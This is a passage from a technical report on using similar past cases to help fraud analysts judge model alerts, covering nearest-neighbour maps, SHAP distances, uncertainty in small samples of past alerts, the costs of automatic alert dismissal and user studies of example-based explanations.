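where hⱼ is the j-th number in that layer. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, trace this idea to Rich Caruana and colleagues in 1999. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors extends it to several layers.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) applies the last-layer distance to recordings of single heartbeats. The network represents each beat by 32 numbers, and the display shows the 50 nearest training beats. It orders them by similarity but doesn't show the distances, because the designers considered the distances meaningless to users and found that the points often overlapped.

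The neighbours were poor matches for rare types of beat. One type of irregular beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, too little to fill the list with good matches, and the network classified 70.5% of such beats correctly. The doctors and medical students who tried the display did not think of this explanation until the researchers told them. A fraud team would have the same difficulty with a new scheme if it had only eight known cases to fill a list of 50.

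A network trained to separate two classes may discard differences within each class. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested this by randomly merging the classes of existing data sets into two and training models to tell those two apart. The nearest training case by last-layer distance came from the same original class as the test case 63% of the time, no better than the 64% for raw inputs. Using the vectors of outputs from all the layers, and comparing their directions instead of their distance, raised this to 74%. For fraud alerts, the nearest cases by last-layer distance might mix stolen cards with hijacked accounts, which an analyst would check differently.

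Another option is to compare cases by how much each number in the last layer contributes to the score of the predicted class. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating these contributions by multiplying each number by its weight in that score. Suppose the layer contains two numbers, and only the first affects the fraud score, with a weight of 3. If an alert has the values (2, 5), a past case with (2, 1) is at distance 4 by the raw numbers but at distance 0 by their contributions. A second past case with (1, 5) is at distance 1 by the raw numbers and 3 by their contributions. The second case is therefore nearest by the raw numbers, and the first is nearest by their contributions.

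Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several ways of weighting features and found that the neighbours reproduced the network's predictions most closely when features were weighted by their contributions. Reproducing the predictions is the right criterion for explaining a network, but neighbours that always do so will also reproduce its mistakes.

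### Neighbours that always agree with the model

Hanawa and colleagues set a minimum requirement that the most similar training case should belong to the predicted class. They consider it nonsensical to explain that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog. Distance measured on the last layer met this requirement 88% of the time, and distance measured on raw inputs met it 62% of the time.

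This requirement works against an analyst checking a fraud alert, who should see the most similar past payment even if it was honest. The best measure in the test, at 99.6%, compares the directions in which two cases would push the model's parameters during training. Calculating this for a new case requires assuming that the predicted class is correct, so the measure would almost always match a fraud alert with a past fraud, even if the alert was false.

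Supporting cases can still expose a mistake if they look unlike the case under review. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 people who judged a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours by contributions, and the other saw three typical examples of the predicted digit. The formula that ranks the typical examples compares each candidate with an average image of that digit, not with the new image.

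People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and took 12.9 seconds per item, while those who saw nearest neighbours judged 65% correctly and took 15.7 seconds. The group that saw typical examples was better at noticing wrong readings and about equally willing to accept right ones. A nearest neighbour of a badly written digit may be badly written too, which makes a wrong reading look reasonable, whereas a typical example makes the mismatch obvious.

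This may not work for fraud, because many false alarms look like typical fraud. Both displays in the experiment also contained only examples of the predicted class. An analyst who sees three past frauds cannot tell how many similar payments were honest.

### Drawing and reading the map

The Rabobank system draws the neighbours using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the calculated distances as closely as possible. The match is usually imperfect. For example, a flat surface cannot show four cases all at equal distances from one another.

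Weerts and colleagues assume that an analyst will pay more attention to closer points. They represent this with a weighted share of positive neighbours:

confidence = Σⱼ (yⱼ ÷ dⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (1 ÷ dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the distance from the alert to neighbour j, and yⱼ is 1 if that neighbour was fraud and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neighbours are a fraud at distance 1 and honest payments at distances 2 and 4. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the weighted share of fraud is 1 ÷ 1.75, or 0.57. Without weights, the share is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

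The formula weights near-duplicates very heavily. With one fraud at distance 0.01 and nine honest payments at distance 1, the confidence is 0.92. If a past case is identical to the alert, the distance is zero and the formula fails, so Weerts and colleagues replace the zero with a number smaller than the distance to any other neighbour.

### The simulated analyst

Weerts and colleagues used this formula in place of an analyst. They divided each of four data sets into training data, test data and "production" data, which represented cases arriving after the model was in use. They trained a random forest on the training data and put the training and test data in the case base. Every production case that the model classified as positive became an alert.

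They then ranked the alerts by the simulated analyst's confidence and by the model's own score, and compared the average precision of the two rankings. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each true positive, counting only the alerts ranked up to that point. If the true positives are in first and third place, average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 0.83.

Weerts and colleagues combined each distance for finding neighbours with each distance for weighting them, and also with no weighting. They tested every combination with k ranging from 1 to 500. The table summarises the results averaged over all values of k.

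| Data set | Simulated analyst compared with model score | Best distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | Mostly better | SHAP values |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Mostly better | SHAP values |
| Churn (customers who leave) | Mostly better | Feature values or local weights for finding neighbours, local weights for the map |
| Adult (people with high incomes) | Worse | SHAP values |

SHAP distance was best on three of the four data sets, including the one from the bank. On the Adult data, the simulated analyst did better than the model only within a narrow range of k. On the fraud and Phoneme data, the analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to do better than the model. This is a reason to show more than the single most similar case, which is all that Nugent and Cunningham proposed showing. Ignoring distance gave the worst results on every data set.

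Distance matters, but displays that show only the order of the neighbours, such as the heartbeat display, leave it out. The choice of k also matters, so an analyst who expects fraud could move the slider until the display supports that view. A bank might do better to test values of k on past alerts and limit the slider to those that work, as Weerts and colleagues suggest.

### How much of the gain comes from similar explanations

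The simulation used no real analysts. It assumes that analysts combine the points exactly as the formula does, use exact distances instead of the map's approximate ones, and consider nothing else. In effect, it compares a nearest-neighbour classifier with a random forest. A real analyst might do better by noticing a relevant detail, or worse by fixing on one memorable case. The comparison also tests only how the alerts are ranked, so it does not establish that 57% of alerts with a confidence of 0.57 are fraud.

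The comparison also gave the two sides different information, because the case base included the labelled test data while the model had learned only from the training data. Some of the simulated analyst's advantage may come from having more labelled cases. Researchers could find out how much by retraining the model on both sets or removing the test data from the case base.

This extra information could help in practice, because a bank can add newly investigated cases to the case base every day without retraining its model. But that benefit would come from the fresh data and would not depend on comparing explanations. The comparison between the four distances is fairer because they all used the same case base.

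Training cases may cause another problem for SHAP distance, because the model may have memorised them. An honest payment that would score 0.6 if it were new might score only 0.2. Its SHAP values would then have a lower total, which would put it further from the alerts it resembles, so the map around a false alarm could contain too few honest payments. A bank can avoid this by storing only cases that the model did not train on, though this leaves it with fewer cases.

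### What four analysts thought of it

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried the system individually, thinking aloud as they worked. In a survey afterwards, they rated it on average 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. Their comments indicated that the map made their intuitions about which fraud-detection rules to trust more concrete. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most with alerts that an analyst does not yet have a strong intuition about. Such alerts will keep appearing because banks constantly retrain their models.

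These ratings show that the analysts liked the system, but not that it improved their decisions. They rated the whole screen, including the model score and SHAP chart, and had no version without the map to compare it with. Adhikari (2018), in *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, compared similar examples with feature importance. Participants rated the examples higher for transparency and for their own confidence, but this study also measured how helpful people found the explanations, not whether they decided correctly. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, report that fewer than 1% of papers on case-based explanation included any controlled user study.

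### Later work on neighbours in explanation space

More recent results give SHAP distance only modest support. In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) studied naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They predicted each case's class from its single nearest neighbour, comparing three distances derived from the model. Across 12 data sets, average accuracy was 83.12% with the distance between Shapley values and 82.64% and 82.25% with the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the Adult and Phoneme data, one of the other distances did slightly better. None of the three used plain feature values, so the study does not test the main contrast in the Rabobank simulation.

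Other researchers have used SHAP values to look for groups of cases. Weerts and colleagues noticed that the explanations of the bank's transactions formed a few clusters, and that the model performed worse in some of them than in others. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports that clusters of SHAP values revealed subgroups that could not be distinguished in the raw data. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), the SHAP values from three different classifiers showed the same two subgroups within one class, most clearly for a neural network. Both papers used simulated data for these tests, so real fraud cases may not separate into groups as clearly.

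Lemaire and Clérot also proved that, for their classifier, two cases with close Shapley values must have similar predicted probabilities. SHAP in general has a similar property, because two cases with the same contributions always have the same score. So the SHAP neighbours of an alert are mostly cases with similar scores, and the share of fraud among them is close to the local precision.

This could help with the 400 alerts discussed earlier, which all scored 0.8 although one of their two patterns was fraud far more often than the other. SHAP distance will separate the two patterns if they get their scores from different features, but not if they differ only in a fact that the model ignores.

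The Rabobank system can reduce this risk because it can use one distance to choose the neighbours and another to place them on the map. A bank could choose neighbours by SHAP values and then place them by the facts of each case, so that the $60,000 payment would appear far from the $10,100 alert. In the simulation, choosing neighbours by SHAP values gave top results on the fraud and Phoneme data whichever distance the map used.

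## What a cluster of false positives near an alert shows

Suppose an analyst looks up the 20 past alerts most similar to a new one and finds that 17 were false positives and 3 were fraud. Weerts and colleagues treat a cluster like this as a reason to trust the new alert less. How much less the analyst should trust it depends on why the false positives occurred, how many past alerts there are and how the bank learned their outcomes.

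### Why errors cluster

Some of the most detailed evidence on clusters of false alarms comes from program checking, in which software searches source code for likely bugs without running it. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) analysed reports on two large programs, including the Linux operating system. People had already classified each report as a real bug or a false alarm.

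Kremenek and colleagues found several reasons for the clusters. One mistake in a tool's analysis can cause a series of false alarms. For example, a checker that could not handle a particular type of lock raised 14 in a single Linux file. A programmer who writes something in an unusual way that the tool analyzes incorrectly will probably do so again. The rule the tool enforces may also have legitimate exceptions, such as code that runs only while the computer starts up, and the tool will flag them every time.

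Fraud models can go wrong in similar ways, as with the hotel chain mentioned earlier, whose late charges look suspicious. A card terminal set to the wrong time could make lunchtime payments look like they happened at night, producing dozens of nearly identical alerts.

The model may also lack the information that separates honest cases from fraudulent ones. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 865 alerts from the program-checking tool CodeQL, 95.66% of which were false. Many concerned cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts harmful code into a web page. More than 30% of those alerts, across more than 15 projects, were false for the same reason: the software that builds the pages already made the inserted text harmless.

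An analyst who has the missing information can sometimes divide a cluster. Suppose 16 of the 20 past alerts were for customers who had told the bank they would be travelling, and all 16 payments were honest. Three of the other four were fraud. If the customer behind the new alert gave no notice of travel, those four cases are the most relevant, and they support the alert, though four is a very small sample.

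Clusters also form where the training data were sparse or wrong. A bank that has just launched a student card has few examples of how students spend, so its model may give high scores to legitimate payments that resemble other customers' fraud. If customers of a subscription service often reported forgotten charges as fraud, the model will have learned to flag that service's legitimate charges.

Real bugs cluster too, because a programmer who does not know a rule breaks it repeatedly. Kremenek and colleagues found Linux routines with 17, 23 and 28 errors of one type. To measure the clustering, they grouped reports by location and counted how many were in groups containing only real bugs or only false positives. They then shuffled the reports among the groups to see how many would land in such groups by chance. The table gives the results for Linux.

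| Grouped by | Reports that share a group with another report | Share of these in all-real or all-false groups | Same share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function (a small unit of code) | 35% | 85% | 41% |
| File | 70% | 62% | 27% |
| Directory | 97% | 15% | 4% |

Outcomes are most uniform in the narrowest groups, but most reports have no neighbour in such a group. Grouping by directory gives nearly every report some neighbours, though their outcomes are usually mixed. A fraud team faces the same trade-off when choosing between a customer's own past alerts, which are few, and all the alerts at a merchant.

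In Linux, 35% of all reports were false alarms, compared with 78% of reports that shared a function with at least one other false alarm. With at least two others, the share was 60%, so more false alarms in the same function did not always make a report more likely to be false. In the second program, which was commercial, the share rose at each step, from 48% to 72% to 97%. Payments have no exact equivalent of a function, so these percentages don't apply to fraud, but they show how informative a well-chosen group can be.

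### Two ways to count the neighbours

A map of similar payments can contain two kinds of honest neighbour: false positives, which the model flagged, and true negatives, which it did not. An earlier example had 50 neighbours:

| | Fraud | Honest | Share that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 1 | 39 | 2.5% |
| All neighbours | 4 | 46 | 8% |

The share of fraud is 8% among all neighbours and 30% among those that were past alerts, which is the local precision. The two figures need different benchmarks, because the 8% compares with the example queue's base rate of 1% and the 30% with its overall precision of 40%. Fraud is therefore eight times as common among the neighbours as in the queue, and local precision is somewhat below the overall figure. An analyst who compared the 8% with the 40% would conclude that the model's alerts were much less precise than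 usual in this neighbourhood, when their precision is fairly ordinary.

Local precision is usually the better guide, because the new payment is an alert too. Most of the 40 unflagged neighbours probably lack whatever raised the new payment's score. With SHAP distance, the two figures are usually close.

Weerts and colleagues describe false positives among the neighbours as the warning sign, but their simulated analyst used the distance-weighted share of fraud among all neighbours. In that formula, a true negative counts against an alert just as much as a false positive at the same distance. Their simulation therefore did not test how well a cluster of false positives identifies wrong alerts. They suggest showing how the model performed on each neighbour with colours or shapes, which would let an analyst ignore the true negatives.

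The drawback of local precision is that it depends on fewer cases, in this example 10 instead of 50.

### How much a few past alerts can show

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share. If a fraction p of n past alerts were fraud, the 95% interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

It contains every value of the true precision for which the observed share would be less than 1.96 standard deviations away.

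An analyst can also combine the local record with the record of the whole queue. A Beta(4,6) prior treats the example queue's 40% precision as though it came from ten earlier alerts, four of them fraud. The estimate for the new alert is then

(4 + frauds among similar alerts) ÷ (10 + number of similar alerts)

| Similar past alerts | Frauds | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval | Estimate with the prior |
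|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 43% | 27% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% | 23% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 23% | 17% |

Five false alarms in a row are weaker evidence than 17 out of 20, though they may look more worrying. The interval for their fraud rate includes the queue's 40%, so the neighbourhood could be no worse than the rest of the queue. Five alerts chosen at random from this queue would all be false about 8% of the time. The interval for 3 frauds in 20 lies entirely below 40%, and the estimate with the prior is also lower than for the five alerts. The 3 frauds in 10 from the previous example are hardly evidence of anything unusual.

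A team should choose the prior's weight, which is ten alerts here, based on how much precision has varied between neighbourhoods in the past. If precision has rarely been far from 40%, a prior worth 100 alerts would be more suitable. The estimates would then be 36% for 3 frauds in 20 and 38% for none in five, so neither cluster would lower the estimate much.

### Bad neighbourhoods that arise by chance

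Even if every alert had exactly a 40% chance of being fraud, some neighbourhoods would contain unusually few frauds. A group of 20 alerts would contain three or fewer about 1.6% of the time. If each of the 200 alerts in the example queue had its own 20 neighbours, about three of the 200 would appear doubtful purely by chance.

Whether those three matter depends on how common bad neighbourhoods are. Suppose that 20 of the 200 alerts are in neighbourhoods where precision is only 15%, and that precision is 40% around the rest. About 13 of the 20 would have three or fewer frauds among their neighbours, and so would about three of the others, so most alerts with this pattern would be in bad neighbourhoods. If only two alerts were in bad neighbourhoods, about one of them would show the pattern, as would about three of the others, so most of the warnings would be wrong.

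The danger is greater if someone goes looking for bad groups. A team that divides 2,000 past alerts into 100 groups of 20, by merchant or country for example, has an 80% chance of finding at least one group with three or fewer frauds, even if the true fraud rate is the same in every group. The team would have to ignore every group with more than one fraud to reduce the chance of a false discovery to about 5%. An analyst who tries several distance measures or numbers of neighbours is also searching, usually without counting the attempts.

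Deng's method for deciding which payments a bank can safely approve or block without review addresses a version of this problem by fixing the period from which it takes evidence before anyone looks at the errors. A team that chose the best of M periods after seeing the errors would have to correct for having made M attempts. A fraud team can do a simple check by finding a suspicious group in one month's alerts and calculating its precision in the next month's. If the group was only unlucky, its precision should return to about 40%.

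### Neighbours that are not independent

These calculations treat every past alert as separate evidence, but several alerts can come from one event. *SWIRL* (2025), which presents a tool for summarising program warnings, cites Fry and Weimer's finding that reports about the same element of a file are likely to be duplicates. Similarly, one customer's shopping trip might produce five fraud alerts that a single phone call would resolve.

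If each source contributes m alerts, and outcomes from the same source have a correlation of r, then n alerts are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose the 20 neighbours come from four customers, with five alerts each and a correlation of 0.8. They are worth about 4.8 independent alerts, and the interval for local precision widens from 5% to 36% to about 2% to 59%. It now includes 40%.

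A shared source makes the false positives weaker evidence against the new alert only if that alert comes from a different source. If one faulty card terminal caused all 17 false positives, they are poor evidence about a payment made elsewhere but strong evidence about the next payment from that terminal. The 78% figure for Linux functions reflects the same kind of dependence. An analyst needs to see where the neighbours came from as well as how many there are.

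### Errors in the record of past alerts

A large and varied set of neighbours can still be misleading if the model has nearly memorised them from its training data. Suppose the model would flag all 20 neighbouring payments if they were new, although only 8 are fraudulent. Because it saw them in training, it flags the 8 frauds but perhaps only 2 of the 12 honest payments, so local precision appears to be 80% when it should be 40%. The safest record is of alerts the model raised before anyone knew the outcome.

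A different problem arises when a bank learns the truth only about the cases it investigates. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers, which typically investigate only the claims that a model scores highest. In the paper's simulations, this practice could prevent the model from ever learning the correct relationship between a claim's features and fraud. The model did appear to learn it when the insurer chose claims at random, giving those with higher scores a higher chance of being investigated.

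Doubt about a cluster can also reinforce itself. Suppose a team finds 3 frauds among 20 alerts, then dismisses the next 80 similar alerts without checking them and records them all as false positives. The record now shows 3 frauds in 100 alerts, with an interval of about 1% to 8% for the fraud rate. If the true rate stayed at 15%, the team missed 12 frauds, and the record makes dismissing the next alert look even safer.

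Reviewers' mistakes enter the record too. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery platform on which some couriers steal orders. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew exactly who the thieves were. The platform's risk system warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and later deactivated 203 of them. Of those 203, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 it never deactivated. Someone who treated deactivation as the truth would think that 31% of the warnings were right, when the real figure was 69%.

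In one of the benchmark's tasks, an AI model must find thieves among couriers whom the system warned later in the year but did not deactivate. The instructions recommended using the earlier decisions as a guide. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained classifiers on those decisions, and they reached an AUROC of 0.93 when tested against the same kind of decisions, but the model caught none of the 78 thieves. The AUROC measured only how well the classifiers reproduced the earlier decisions, including the mistakes. Given a shorter prompt that did not mention those decisions, the same model compared delivery evidence with the destination buildings and caught 40 thieves without banning an innocent courier. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the mistakes in the earlier decisions may not explain the whole difference.

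A cluster of recent "false positives" near an alert may consist partly of frauds that nobody has reported yet. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method that flagged seven merchants and 466 users linked to them. At first only 81 of the users were known fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%. About 15 months later, the researchers checked a random sample of 20 of the other 385 users. The platform had deactivated all 20, and their case notes were consistent with payment fraud.

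A team can wait for outcomes, but its evidence will be old. If outcomes take 60 days and the team combines 31 days of alerts, the evidence is 75 days old on average, and fraud may have changed since. Deng proves that past outcomes alone cannot establish the current risk by describing two situations with identical records up to today. In one, every payment the system is about to approve is fraudulent, and in the other none is. Any conclusion about today's alerts therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly fraud can change.

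In Deng's test on online payments, the limit for automatic approval was 2% fraud. The method could handle 84.4% of payments without review when Deng assumed the risk would stay constant, but only 5.4% when Deng allowed for it to grow by 0.05 percentage points a day.

### Lower priority or dismissal

With the prior, the alert with 3 frauds among its 20 neighbours has an estimated 23% chance of being fraud. Reviewers can reasonably check it after alerts with a 40% chance, but dismissing 100 such alerts would let about 23 frauds through. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, the cut-off for blocking is 10%, well below 23%.

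Program checkers offer a precedent for reordering a queue without deleting anything from it. Z-ranking, which Ted Kremenek and Dawson Engler introduced in 2003, puts first the reports from code where the rule usually holds and the tool has raised few reports. It moves sudden bursts of reports towards the end because they often come from a mistake in the analysis. The order is set before review begins and does not change in response to what reviewers find.

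Kremenek and colleagues therefore developed Feedback-Rank, which estimates the probability that each report is a real bug, using the outcomes of other reports in the same function, file and directory. After every inspection, it updates the probabilities and presents the most probable bug next. If several reports are equally probable, it chooses the one whose outcome would reveal most about the others.

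They tested Feedback-Rank by replaying reports whose outcomes they knew. In one test on the commercial program, it started with the outcomes of 90% of the reports. On average, it found all 31 bugs in the remainder after presenting 3 of the 28 false alarms. In the same test on Linux, it found all 42 bugs after 9 of 21 false alarms. The gain was small where errors did not cluster. For one Linux checker with only 20 reports, Feedback-Rank did no better than a random order when it started without any outcomes.

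The model behind Feedback-Rank divides Linux functions into a good group, in which 97% of reports were real bugs on average, and a bad group, in which 26% were. A programmer who skipped the functions in the bad group would have avoided many false alarms but also missed real bugs.

### What automatic dismissal has cost

Organisations with very large alert streams cannot review everything, so some dismiss alerts automatically. *Carbon Filter* describes a system that groups security alerts by command line, the text instruction that started the program involved. In one month's data, about 102 million alerts formed 16,299 clusters of nearly identical command lines, and 1,638 of them held 54.5% of the alerts.

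The clusters come from alerts without known outcomes, so their size alone does not prove that they are harmless. The system's designers reject dismissing an alert because of its command line alone, since attackers often misuse legitimate software. The system therefore also checks 28 other features, such as the program's reputation and digital signature, and dismisses an alert only if all of them are normal for its cluster. If analysts find a single malicious alert in a cluster, they mark the whole cluster as contaminated, and a separate scoring method handles its later alerts. A cluster with 3 frauds in 20 alerts would fall well short of that standard.

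The designers tested the system on two sets of alerts that analysts had labelled. In the first set, it removed 82.5% of the false alerts and none of the malicious ones. But this set contained only 32 different malicious alerts, too few to rule out a loss rate of about 10%. The designers had also excluded alerts that the analysts disagreed on, which were probably among the hardest. In the second set, the system removed 84% of the false alerts and 5.7% of the malicious ones.

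The loss in the second set looks much smaller as a share of everything the system removed, because malicious alerts made up less than 0.1% of that total. Like accuracy, this figure can look good just because real attacks are rare.

Guan and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Their system, Memoir, uses a language model to turn groups of past false alarms into general explanations, then checks whether any of these explanations applies to a new alert. This is more careful than relying on resemblance, because two alerts can look alike but differ in whether an attacker controls the input. With the older model GPT-4o, Memoir closed every false alarm in the test and was right in 97.66% of closures. It also closed three of the six real vulnerabilities. Since 95.66% of the alerts in the full benchmark were false, closing every alert would have been right almost as often.

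Guan and colleagues also tried the system on software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where it cut one tool's false alarms from 149 to 8. They caution that this does not show whether the real vulnerabilities remained in the queue.

Language models have made similar mistakes when judging alerts one at a time. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gave two Google models security alerts from a simulated company network and the evidence behind each one. The models closed about 90% of the false alerts, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But of 59 alerts that showed part of a real attack, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 and the stronger Gemini 4 closed 21. An attack can cause several alerts, so closing one does not always hide it, but 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left after flash-lite's review, and 12 had none after Gemini 4's.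 Precision rose from 57% to 88% with both models, so a team tracking only precision would have seen a large improvement.

### How much evidence dismissal needs

Dismissing a fraud alert usually means approving the payment, so Deng's requirements for automatic approval give an idea of how much evidence a team would need. The evidence has to come from random audits, in which analysts investigate some payments whatever their scores. If the audits find no fraud at all, the smallest sufficient number is

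n = log δ ÷ log(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up

where α is the highest acceptable fraud rate, ρ is an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since the audits, and δ is the accepted chance of approving a group that is too risky. With a limit of 2%, a 5% chance of error and no allowance for change, a team needs 149 audits without a single fraud. An allowance of one percentage point raises this to 299, and with an allowance of two points no number is enough.

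Real groups usually contain some fraud, and a method that considers many groups must also correct for having searched through them. In one of Deng's examples, 85 of the 6,643 audits used to justify approving the lowest-scoring payments found fraud. The observed rate was 1.28%, and the upper bound was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit.

Audits use the analyst time that dismissing alerts is meant to save. In Deng's test on online payments, with outcomes arriving three days late, people had to review 27.0% of all payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10% and 37.6% when it was 30%. At 5%, the method had too few audits to approve enough payments automatically, while at 30% the audits themselves became the main workload. A team that audited 10% of the alerts it dismissed from a cluster would have to dismiss about 1,490 to get 149 audits, which is more than seven times the number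 of alerts in the whole example queue.

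## Tests in which people are shown similar cases or reliability scores

The four analysts at Rabobank liked seeing similar cases, but nobody measured whether the map improved their decisions. Other researchers have measured such effects with images, medical data and census records. In most of their tests, participants had to accept or reject a model's predictions, and the researchers knew which predictions were wrong.

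### Physicians reading heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* compared its heartbeat display with LIME. With each display, eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students classified 12 beats as normal or one of three irregular types. The first display showed the 50 nearest neighbours, with their traces overlaid and a count of their classes. The second showed the model's prediction, its probability and highlights on the parts of the beat that LIME rated most important. Participants used these two in random order, then a third display that added a tool for editing the beat to see how the neighbours changed. Four of the 12 predictions in each display were wrong.

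| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editing tool | 67% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. With neighbours, it was the other way round.

All the participants gave the prediction less weight when the neighbours' traces varied a lot. They also considered why the traces varied. One physician thought some variation was natural for one beat because the beat was untidy, but for another beat took variation as a reason to seek more information. Eight participants compared neighbours from different classes. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, so the display's prediction was "normal". A physician noticed that the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, but the beat under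 review and its irregular neighbours did not. The physician correctly called the beat irregular. A reliability score based on the share of neighbours in each class would have supported the wrong answer.

When shown highlights, seven participants leaned towards the right answer but then talked themselves into a wrong prediction. One physician started to say that a beat was abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features that made it seem normal. The highlights marked part of the trace but didn't show which of its features mattered. One participant asked whether it was the height or the width of the highlighted section.

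The sample was small. Fourteen people each judged four wrong predictions per display, which makes 56 judgements, so the drop from 73% to 48% is about 14 judgements. Many participants who did not agree with a wrong prediction wanted to know more about the signal or the patient before deciding whether to reject it. That is useful if the reviewer can order a test or phone a customer, but it is not the same as spotting the error. The experiment also had no display with the prediction alone, so it can't show whether the neighbours helped or the highlights did harm.

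### Neighbours and LIME on the same tasks

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared LIME explanations with similar training cases in a study of 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again after seeing the model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with a LIME explanation, and the other eight came with the two nearest training cases, each shown with its true answer and the model's prediction for it. The researchers included extra model errors, so that the model was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

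| Task | Alone | With LIME | With two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants who were shown neighbouring cases were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have made them right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions, so they must have done more than copy.

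When the model was right, both LIME and neighbours made people more accurate than they were working alone. When it was wrong, LIME lowered their accuracy, while neighbours left it about the same as working alone.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Most of them took it as a warning if the model had been wrong about the neighbours. LIME didn't show whether the model had been right about similar cases, and only a few participants noticed when the features counted about equally for and against the prediction. But correct predictions for the two neighbours are weak evidence that the model is right about a new case, because two cases are very few and both came from the training data, which the model may have memorised.

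The layout may also have affected the results. LIME's coloured highlights covered the text of the biographies, and one participant said the highlights made them "think less". The neighbours appeared separately, so participants could read the case before looking at them. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory because the sample was small. They also did not test a condition in which participants saw only the prediction.

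Other experiments have found the opposite. Chen and colleagues cite Wang and Yin, who found that examples did less than feature explanations to help people rely on a model appropriately. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, in which people followed the model more often when it was confident but wrong if they saw examples rather than explanations based on features or rules. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the displays differed. Wang and Yin, for instance, looked for examples with different true labels, whereas Chen and colleagues took the two nearest cases whatever their labels.

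Testing every variant on people is expensive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of participants and prompts them with a census record, a prediction and two neighbours in much the same format. Such simulations could help researchers choose which displays to test, but they are evidence about reviewers only if the models make the same mistakes as people.

### Neighbours that change what people see

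In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked 149 online workers to predict how a classifier would label photographs as baseball or not baseball. For each of 60 photographs, participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what it was. In the first block of 20, everyone saw only the photograph. In the other two blocks, one group also saw the four photographs nearest to it according to the classifier's internal features.

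In the last block, participants who were shown neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's answer for an average of 14.3 photographs out of 20, compared with 12.8 for those who weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but neighbours only brought people to about the score they would have got by always predicting that the classifier would be right. That score was 14, because the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the classifier classified 14 correctly in every block.

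Participants appear to have followed the majority of the neighbours. They did better than the other group on photographs where most neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse where few did.

The neighbours also seem to have affected how people saw the photograph itself. The group shown neighbours correctly recognised whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time before seeing any neighbours, but only 92.4% and 93.4% of the time in the next two blocks. The other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of those shown neighbours got the class right, compared with 99% of those who were not.

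Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours came from the other class, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But an analyst faces the same situation when a false alarm is surrounded by past frauds, and might start to suspect a payment they would otherwise have recognised as honest. The neighbours would then weaken the analyst's independent judgement, which is the main reason for having a person check the alert.

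### Birds that look alike

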